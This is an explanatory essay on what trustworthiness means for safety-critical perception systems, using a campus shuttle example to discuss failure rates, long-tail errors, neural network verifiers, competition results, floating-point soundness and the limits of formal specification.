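# What trustworthiness means for safety-critical perception systems with verified components and rare failures

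## What does it mean to call a perception system trustworthy?

A perception system combines sensors with software that turns their raw data into statements about surrounding objects and free space. Automated cars, delivery robots and driverless trains depend on such systems. The output is typically a list: a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, a parked van on the left, clear road in between. Other software uses the list to plan a path and control the brakes and steering. The perception system is safety-critical when a wrong or missing entry can lead to injury or death.

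Engineers can prove mathematically that some parts of a safety-critical perception system behave as specified. But the part that recognises pedestrians is usually a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples. It will sometimes be wrong, and the errors that remain after development tend to occur in rare scenes. Whether the whole system counts as trustworthy depends on what trustworthiness requires and what evidence could show that the system meets those requirements.

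### From sensor to object list

Most designs follow a similar path. A camera records images, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) records a cloud of points, and a radar records echoes that give distance and speed. Ordinary software, which programmers write line by line, stamps these data with the time, corrects for lens distortion and places everything in one coordinate frame. A neural network, the detector, then takes the image or point cloud and produces candidate objects. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes one notation in which each object in a frame has an identifier, a class such as "car", a probability such as 0.9, and a box that marks its position. Ordinary software then drops the weak candidates, links detections from successive frames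 into one moving object and merges the results from different sensors into the object list.

The detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. Some designs also learn the tracking or the merging. A verified component is one for which someone has proved a stated property under stated assumptions. Software that compares distances and speeds suits such proofs because a few inequalities can express what it must do.

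Suppose a driverless shuttle runs along a fixed campus route at 8 metres per second. A neural network processes ten camera frames per second and adds the pedestrians it detects to an object list. The braking controller is ordinary software, and its developers have proved that if the list contains a pedestrian standing in the shuttle's path while more than 12 metres remain, the shuttle stops before reaching that person. The proof assumes that the brakes take half a second to act, during which the shuttle travels 4 metres, and then slow it at 4 metres per second squared, which takes another 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 metres. The shuttle therefore stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian who enters the list at 14 metres. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the shuttle does not brake, and the theorem is still true because it covers only pedestrians on the list.

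A demand on this system is one encounter with a pedestrian in its path. The detector fails on a demand if the pedestrian is still missing from the object list when 12 metres remain, so a single bad frame is not yet a failure. If the pedestrian comes into view at 40 metres, the detector has 3.5 seconds, or about 35 frames, before that point. These frames are not independent chances, because whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as low sun behind the person or an odd outline, is usually still there in the next.

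### Trust, trustworthiness and dependability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. It also distinguishes justified trust, which rests for instance on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Passengers who have ridden the shuttle for a year without incident have some justification for trusting it, even if the detector has a weakness that no encounter has yet exposed. Trust is also generally a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X, so calling the shuttle trustworthy conveys little unless we specify what it is trusted to do.

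Much of the philosophical literature concerns trust between people, and many philosophers would say that we merely rely on machines, since a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but not betray them. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance may be explicit, even contractual, but it may also be unthinking, or unwilling where there is no alternative. They also suggest that the less provision a system has for tolerating another system's failures, the more trust it places in that system. By this measure, the shuttle's design places complete trust in the detector, whether or not anyone ever decided that the detector deserved it, because the controller brakes only for objects on the object list.

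Avižienis and colleagues call the property that would warrant such trust dependability, and they define it in two ways. The first definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The second is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They needed the second because real systems usually fail at some point, and the first gives no criterion for whether a system that has failed is still dependable. Dependability includes several attributes, such as reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service) and safety (absence of catastrophic consequences). These attributes can conflict, as in a shuttle that stops for every shadow, which is safe but barely available. A system has each attribute only to a degree, in a probabilistic sense, because faults are unavoidable.

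*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to its notes, "verifiable" includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence, which makes it broader than formal proof, so a well-kept test record could qualify. Under the same notes, the characteristics that need checking vary with the product and its context.

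Avižienis and colleagues compared dependability with an earlier notion of trustworthiness and judged the two essentially equivalent in their goals, but the choice of definition matters in at least one case. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred million, but nobody can show this. The shuttle may well qualify as dependable under the alternate definition of dependability, since its failures are rare enough, but it is not trustworthy under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires a system to meet expectations demonstrably. The stricter definition seems better for a machine that can kill someone, because regulators and pedestrians can judge the machine only by the evidence. The weak point of the ISO/IEC wording is "expectations", since passengers who expect perfection will find no system trustworthy and an operator who expects little will find many. A usable claim of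 trustworthiness therefore has to state the expectation, preferably as a number.

### What counts as a failure

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. Verification checks a system against given properties, and validation, in their usage, checks the specification itself. Suppose the specification requires the detector to report every person who stands or walks in the shuttle's path. The detector could meet this requirement perfectly, and the shuttle could still run over someone who has fallen and is lying on the road. Verification would find no defect, so only validation, which checks whether "stands or walks" was the right requirement, could catch the problem in advance.

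"Validation" has a different sense in the car industry, which can mislead a reader of safety documents. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), uses the word for the assurance, based on examination and tests, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. One example it gives of a target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A system with a gap in its specification can pass such a run if the missing case does not come up.

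Specifications are harder to write for learned components. The braking controller's specification is an inequality over speeds and distances. For the detector, Bensalem and colleagues observe that the straightforward kind of specification is a limit on the error rate, and they quote a slogan of the field, "data is the new specification". A limit on the error rate sets how often the detector may be wrong but does not describe the pedestrians it must find.

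Car safety engineers make a related distinction between malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a programming error, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without any such fault in vehicles that rely on sensing their surroundings. A functional insufficiency is a limitation that causes such a hazard. ISO divides these into insufficiencies of specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and performance insufficiencies, such as a sensor's limited range. The limitation causes a hazard only when a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

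ISO accepts that such limitations could be regarded as a kind of design fault, but holds that they need measures of their own. In the shuttle, for example, water in the lidar's connector is a malfunction that a self-test can find. But if a student crosses the road behind a large sheet of cardboard and the object list is empty, the sensors are still working and the network is still computing exactly the function that training gave it, so a diagnostic routine that looks for broken parts would report a healthy vehicle.

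### How often failures happen

If "dependable" means that failures are rare enough, we have to specify how rare, and in what conditions. The operational design domain defines the places, speeds, weather and light in which a system is meant to work. For the shuttle, this might be the campus route, at speeds up to 8 metres per second, in daylight and without snow. The operational profile adds how likely different inputs are in use. Two shuttles can share a design domain but have quite different profiles, for example if only one passes a nursery school.

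With a profile in hand, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) has an exact definition. It is the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn demand:

pfd = Σ OP(x) · err(x), summed over every possible input x

Here OP(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile, and err(x) is 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Bensalem and colleagues write this sum for a classifier and equate it with the pfd in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard. For the shuttle, each x is a whole encounter, and err(x) is 1 when the pedestrian is missing from the list at the 12-metre mark. The sum does not include phantom pedestrians, which cause needless braking and need a separate measure.

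The formula explains why rare scenes matter so much. The long tail is the name for the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together make up a real share of use. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 encounters involve ordinary pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 1 in 100,000. The remaining encounter belongs to the tail, which consists of a thousand different kinds of scene, each of them turning up once in a million encounters, and there the detector misses half. Then

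pfd = 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00051

or about one missed pedestrian in 2,000. The tail supplies 98 per cent of that figure. A team that made the detector flawless on ordinary pedestrians would lower the pfd by only 2 per cent.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used to train or test it. It can change the pfd without any change to the network, because OP(x) changes while err(x) stays the same. If a campus carnival raises the tail's share of encounters from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the same detector misses about 1 pedestrian in 200. The earlier figure, though correct for the profile it was based on, is ten times too low for carnival week.

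More training would not remove all of these errors. Bensalem and colleagues divide the total error into three parts. The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network of the same architecture, and better training can shrink it. The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier, and reducing it requires a different architecture. The Bayes error is the remainder, which arises where the true answer is itself uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently. Training cannot remove the Bayes error, but better data can, which may require a better camera if the error involves a dim shape at the edge of the shuttle's camera range.

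### Three forms of guarantee

Methods of gathering evidence differ in the guarantees they can provide. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that testing and simulation are widely used but provide no formal guarantees. Formal verification provides them, but it has serious trouble scaling and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, since these typically have no mathematical form. Statistical methods suit uncertain models better, but their guarantees are only probabilistic. The possible guarantees are easier to tell apart when written as formulas.

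A universal guarantee states that a property holds for every input in a set:

for all x in S: φ(x, N(x))

S is the set of inputs the claim covers, N(x) is the component's output and φ is the required relation between input and output. For the shuttle's detector, S might contain every image that differs only slightly in each pixel from one photograph of a pedestrian, and φ might require the output "pedestrian" for all of them. The claim is false if any input in S violates φ, and it does not cover inputs outside S, even those that are common on the road.

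Frequencies enter with the probabilistic guarantee, which bounds the pfd at a stated confidence:

P(pfd ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

ε limits how often the system may fail, while δ limits the chance that the evidence wrongly shows the system meeting that limit. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. At 50 encounters a day, a detector at the limit would miss one pedestrian every 200 days on average.

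Bensalem and colleagues advocate a guarantee of essentially this form, which they call statistical. They rank a deterministic guarantee, meaning the complete absence of failures, higher but consider it infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They contrast their position with a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers map the boundary of safe operation and then operate with confidence inside it. They argue that this view may hold mainly for traditional systems with simple and predictable behaviour. It suits the shuttle's controller fairly well but not its detector.

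The theorem about the controller is a conditional guarantee:

A ⇒ G

A is the assumption, here that the pedestrian is on the object list while more than 12 metres remain and that the brakes perform as stated. G is the conclusion that the shuttle stops in time. When A is false the theorem promises nothing. But since G can fail only when A fails, it does yield a bound:

P(not G) ≤ P(not A)

If the brakes always perform as stated, the right-hand side is the detector's pfd. With the figures from the long-tail example, the proof about the controller guarantees that the shuttle fails to stop in time in at most about 1 encounter in 2,000. To lower this bound, the developers would have to improve the detector or add another way of stopping the shuttle, because a more elaborate proof about the same controller, under the same assumption, would not change it.

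## What does a proof about a neural network establish?

The proof about the shuttle's braking controller covers only pedestrians on the object list, so a natural next step is to prove something about the detector itself. Researchers have built tools for this, called verifiers. A verifier takes a trained network and a property written as a formula, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". If it returns "false", it normally also gives a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

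### Local robustness

Nobody has a formula that picks out all images of pedestrians. Work on image networks therefore usually starts from one image and asks whether a slight change to it could alter the network's answer. A network is locally robust at an image x* if no change up to a fixed size ε does so:

for all x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε: class(N(x)) = class(N(x*))

Here N(x) is a list of scores, and class(N(x)) is the class with the highest score. The norm ‖x − x*‖∞ is the largest change in any colour value in the image. The formula is a universal guarantee in which the set S contains the images close to x*. Researchers often give ε as a fraction of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, so ε = 2/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by up to two steps.

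Even this small region contains far too many images to test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each value can take five levels, the number of possible images has more than 2,000 digits. A proof covers all of them, but the formula does not include the true class of x*. If the detector classifies a photograph of a pedestrian as a shadow, a proof of local robustness at that photograph shows only that the detector makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring images.

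*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a network that fails, while an incomplete one leaves some good networks without a proof. A method that searches for counterexamples and approves the network if it finds none is complete in this sense but unsound, because the search may miss one.

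### Bounding the output by hand

Most verifiers work by bounding the outputs that a whole set of inputs can produce. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, is easy to follow on a tiny network. Suppose the network reads a picture of just two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ on a scale from 0 to 10, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Engineers call the function max(0, z) a ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is

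m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

which represents the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for "background". The network answers "pedestrian" whenever this margin m is positive. For the picture (2, 2), h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 0, so m = 3.5.

Now let each pixel change by up to ε = 1, so that both values lie between 1 and 3. Local robustness requires m to stay positive for every such picture. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 and 6, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 − 1 = 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The lowest m that these ranges allow combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. The highest is 6 − 0 − 0.5 = 5.5. Because this interval includes negative numbers, a verifier that uses only this method has to return "unknown".

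The property is in fact true, since m never falls below 1.5 in this region. The computed bound is too low because h₁ equals 2 only when x₁ = 1 and h₂ equals 2 only when x₁ = 3, so no picture produces both values. Interval arithmetic treats the two hidden units as if they could vary independently, although they depend on the same pixels. This is called the dependency problem, and Szász and colleagues note that it can make the computed range of a complex function much too wide. In a deep network, the excess width tends to accumulate because each layer starts from the widened ranges of the layer before.

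### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound divides the region into smaller pieces and bounds the output on each piece separately. Suppose we cut the range of x₁ at 2. Where x₁ is between 1 and 2, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 2 − 1 = 1, so m is at least 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Where x₁ is between 2 and 3, h₁ is at least 3 and h₂ is at most 2, so m is again at least 0.5. The two pieces cover the whole region, so these bounds prove the property that was "unknown" before the cut.

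A verifier can also split on the state of a hidden unit. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and the margin simplifies to

m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5

which is at least 1.5. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 1.5. Here the bound is exact, because x₁ cancels where it should instead of taking two values at once.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Methods such as CROWN replace the range of each unit with a linear formula in the inputs. Over the range from −2 to 2, the ReLU in h₂ never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Putting this into the margin gives

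m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 − 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.5

and the right-hand side is at least 0.5 when both pixels are at least 1. The proof now needs no split at all. The strongest current tools combine linear bounds of this kind with branch-and-bound, and run many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

Refinement cannot prove a false property. With ε = 2, the region includes the picture (2, 0), for which h₁ and h₂ are both 2 and m is −0.5. The network changes its answer on this picture, so the verifier should return it as a counterexample.

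The difficulty with splitting is that each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 20 of them may produce more than a million. The exact problem is NP-complete for common kinds of network, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Verifiers therefore run under a time limit, and a result of "unknown" often means only that the time ran out.

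### Other provable properties

Local robustness is one instance of a more general form, which Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write as

x ∈ D_in ⇒ N(x) ∈ D_out

D_in is a set of inputs, and D_out is the set of outputs that the property permits for them. In an output-range property, both are ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the aerospace company Collins, for a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. When the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

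Monotonicity requires that when one input is larger than another, the network's output for the larger input is no smaller. For example, some databases use a network to predict how many records a query will return, and a broader query should not produce a smaller prediction.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change. A number L is such a bound for the margin m if, for any two inputs, m changes by at most L times the distance between them. To certify an input x*, a program then only has to check that

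m(x*) > L · ε

as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains. Distance here is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L comes from multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a vector. In the two-pixel network each of the two layers stretches by at most √2, so L = 2. With a margin of 3.5 at the picture (2, 2), the check certifies any ε below 3.5 / 2 = 1.75. That happens to be the true limit, but for real networks L is usually pessimistic, because one number has to hold for all inputs. In return the check takes milliseconds, where branch-and-bound may need minutes.

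### From aircraft states to images

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision, is one of the best-known subjects of neural network verification. Each network has 300 hidden units, five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and five outputs for the possible advisories. When researchers first verified properties of these networks in 2017, individual runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

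If a network has five inputs that each have a physical meaning, an engineer can cover a large block of real situations by specifying a range for each one. But an engineer can tell almost nothing about a scene from the range of a pixel's brightness, so proofs about image networks are still mostly limited to small regions around individual pictures.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, is the best guide to what they can do. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on several benchmarks, most of which involve images.

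| Benchmark | Values per input | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool settled 94 per cent of the regular track, but that percentage depends on which instances the benchmarks' proposers chose, so it does not measure how much of a real network's behaviour the tool could verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances about small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, which make up almost a third of the track. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images on which an attack had already found a counterexample and images that a basic method could verify easily.

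The benchmark closest to the shuttle's detector uses YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in images. It replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. An ordinary high-definition camera frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The property requires at least one predicted box to still show the same object with sufficient confidence, however the image changes within the limit. It therefore guards against a missed object but allows phantom objects elsewhere in the image. It applies to the network's raw output, before other software filters the boxes and links them into an object list.

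The competition's two vision transformers are a more modern type of network, but they have only two and three layers. The proposers limited the number of layers because transformers are hard to verify. The networks classify 59.8 and 62.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, so even with a complete set of robustness proofs they would still be wrong on about four pictures in ten.

Network size is only one obstacle to a proof. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, but some of these let only a single pixel vary. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller and classify up to 96 per cent of German road signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of their 45 instances. In at least 36 of them the property was false, because the winner found a counterexample. Some other benchmarks vary the camera's position or the settings of an image generator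 instead of individual pixels, but their proofs also cover only small, chosen regions.

### Certified accuracy

Developers who want a verifiable network usually train it for that purpose. In certified training, they compute bounds like those above while the network is learning and adjust its weights so that it also correctly classifies the worst case near each training image. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

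Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
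| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The first row shows a network that classifies 83.5 per cent of the pictures correctly and has a robustness proof for 66.0 per cent. Timeouts can account for at most 6.6 points of the 17.5-point gap. Most of the rest must be pictures that the network gets right but for which a change of two brightness steps or fewer produces a wrong answer. Requiring robustness to larger changes lowers standard accuracy. At eight steps (8/255), it is only about 57 per cent, which is too low for a pedestrian detector.

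Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. At 2/255 the wide network has higher standard accuracy and lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. If every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the ordinary one 72.6. The published figures therefore do not show which network is more robust.

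For a system like the shuttle, the more serious limits arise because certified accuracy is an average over a test set, with every image counting equally. If one test image in a thousand shows a rare kind of scene, a network with no certificate for any of those images loses at most 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy, yet the long-tail calculation in the previous section suggests that such scenes could account for almost all of the missed pedestrians. The average also gives mistaking a cat for a dog the same weight as mistaking a person for the road.

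A certificate applies only to the image it was computed for, so certificates for a test set don't cover the new frames a shuttle's camera captures. A Lipschitz check is fast enough that the shuttle could in principle run it on each new frame. The check would show whether the detector's answer was stable under small changes to that frame, but not whether the answer was right, so a detector that missed a pedestrian would still pass if its answer was stable.

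### The verified network and the deployed one

The proofs so far have concerned a function that adds and multiplies real numbers. The network in a vehicle uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every step. This means the order in which it adds terms can change their sum.

A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 0 when it computes 1000 + 4 − 1000 from left to right, because it rounds 1004 to 1000 before subtracting. If it computes 1000 − 1000 + 4 instead, it gets 4. Real computers keep more digits but behave the same way. In the common 32-bit format, computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1.

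A single unit in a neural network may add up thousands of terms. Graphics processors split these sums across parallel circuits, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On some systems it also varies between runs. Because rounding errors depend on that order, the same network file can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

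Verifiers also compute with rounded numbers, and careful ones compensate by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes them sound for the network as a function on real numbers, which Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. They proved that this does not guarantee practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed network can produce. If the deployment environment may add the terms of a sum in any order, there are always inputs and an order of evaluation that produce an output outside the verifier's interval.

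The three-digit machine shows how this happens. A verifier that evaluates 1000 − 1000 + 4 doesn't round, so it reports the interval from 4 to 4. This interval contains the true value, but not the 0 that a deployed program outputs if it adds the 4 earlier. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have rounded 1004 down to 1000 for the lower bound and up to 1010 for the upper bound. The final interval, from 0 to 10, would have contained both the true value and the program's output. The proof by Szász and colleagues also rules out some obvious remedies, such as always adding the largest numbers first. They suspect that finding an order that works for every case is computationally intractable in general.

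They also showed experimentally that someone who knows the deployment environment can build a network that passes verification but behaves differently in use. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

Rounding errors seem to have little practical effect on certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray examined a certifier that computes exactly but assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found pairs of inputs that refuted its certificates, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the values of ε that the models' developers had used, his search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour. When he deliberately altered the weights of one model, the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and his search refuted 24 of those certificates. For two other altered models, it refuted 2.5 and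 7.9 per cent of certificates. He attributes the validity of the original models' certificates to those models' tiny rounding errors, whose size the certifier never checks.

Rounding can also falsify properties other than robustness. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. On real numbers, this function never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that the mathematical function is monotonic would be correct, but the program would still violate the property.

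One way to avoid the mismatch is to verify the program code itself with tools that engineers already use on ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent, but usually they returned none. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so for now this approach works only on parts of a network.

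### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have ordinary bugs. VNN-COMP 2026 gives some idea of how often they matter. The organisers awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. In the regular track, they recorded 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from one new tool, Agate, whose author reported a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The other twelve tools produced 180, compared with about 24,000 correct answers. Of those 180, 140 came from a single benchmark, which suggests particular bugs rather than a steady error rate. The winning tool had one such answer.

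These counts probably understate the number of false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as true, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody refuted the additional 77, and ACT received full marks for them. Those proofs may be genuine, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the track.

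Another entrant, SobolBox, can give a right answer without proving it. It samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its author calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still counted 204 of them as verified because they appeared to be correct.

SoundnessBench addresses this problem with planted counterexamples. The team behind α,β-CROWN built networks and properties with known counterexamples designed to be hard for the usual search methods to find. If a tool reports that such a property holds, the organisers can show that it is wrong even if every other entrant missed the counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 instances, only some of which have planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received its only penalty of the regular track on this benchmark. NeuralSAT, which came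 fourth overall, received eight penalties on it. A clean result on SoundnessBench would increase confidence in a verifier, but it cannot establish soundness because the benchmark tests only a limited set of cases.

Rounding makes even the scoring difficult. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026 they have run each counterexample on a fixed version of a standard program and required the input to satisfy the original conditions exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another machine. In the longer term, they want tools to output full proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

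### Proofs that account for rounding

Lipschitz certification is simple enough that Tobler and colleagues could formally verify their certifier's own code. The certifier also computes with exact fractions, so neither a programming error nor its own rounding should produce a false certificate. Murray, who refuted this certifier with his altered models, points out that its guarantee still assumes the network runs in real arithmetic.

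Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding in the network. In outline, it certifies an input only if

m(x*) > L · ε + R

where R bounds the combined effect of rounding at x* and at every other input within distance ε. A larger Lipschitz constant could not do this job, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method also has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. It rejects all the certificates that he had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. The additional term costs some valid certificates, though few on most of the models he tested. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but measurements of the model in higher precision before deployment recovered most of it.

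A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, has verified Murray's theory, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that has not been verified. Tobler and colleagues have verified code, but they make an unrealistic assumption about the network. Combining verified code with Murray's realistic assumption looks feasible, but it would still cover only fairly simple networks. Murray's certifier handles dense networks, in which every unit connects to all units of the next layer, and camera-based detectors generally have a different structure.

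The shuttle's developers could also make the deployed network easier to verify. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are sound in practice if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding. The developers would have to fix the processor, software library and batch size, and confirm that repeated runs give identical outputs. The proof would then apply to the network as it runs in the vehicle, but they would have to run the verifier again if a library update changed the order of a sum.

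## Why can a proof not cover every input that matters?

Suppose the shuttle's developers have a sound verifier and have dealt with rounding, so that every theorem about their detector also holds for the network in the vehicle. They would now like to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian it will ever meet. As a universal guarantee, this reads

for all x in S: if x shows a pedestrian, then N(x) reports one

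where S contains every image that the camera could record on the campus route. No verifier can start work on this property, because nobody has a formula for "x shows a pedestrian", and nobody has one for S either.

### The missing specification

A formula for identifying pedestrians would have to turn an image's thousands or millions of colour values into a yes or a no. A developer might start by requiring an outline with a head above shoulders above two legs. That rule excludes a person in a wheelchair and the student behind the sheet of cardboard, and it includes a life-size poster of a person at a bus stop. Each correction to the rule has further exceptions. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) call it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a component that recognises objects.

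The difficulty comes from the task, so it would remain even if programmers wrote the detector by hand. Engineers train a network largely because they cannot write the rule down. If they had an exact rule that a computer could evaluate quickly, they could use it in the shuttle instead of the network.

The developers do have labelled data, but a set of 100,000 labelled images defines the right answer only for those images. A proof over that set would amount to running the network on each image, which is ordinary testing. The developers could also let a larger network define "pedestrian" and prove that the detector always agrees with it. This theorem would have a precise meaning, but if both networks overlook people behind cardboard, it would be true and the shuttle would still hit the student.

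Long before anyone verified neural networks, Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof of correctness relates a program to a specification, and that people write both. He thought computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". In one of his examples, a program must split a number C into two factors, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but is just as useless.

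In arithmetic, adding a few conditions fixes this. Physical objects are harder to specify, as Smith showed with an imagined contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag could satisfy the contract, and so could a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. A human supplier fills such gaps with common sense, but a verifier checks only the conditions in the formula.

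### Models and the world

Smith was more concerned about specifications that omit part of the world. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the station's radar was picking up echoes from it. The officials assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and they did not retaliate. The radar could produce this false alarm with every part working, which car engineers would now call a functional insufficiency.

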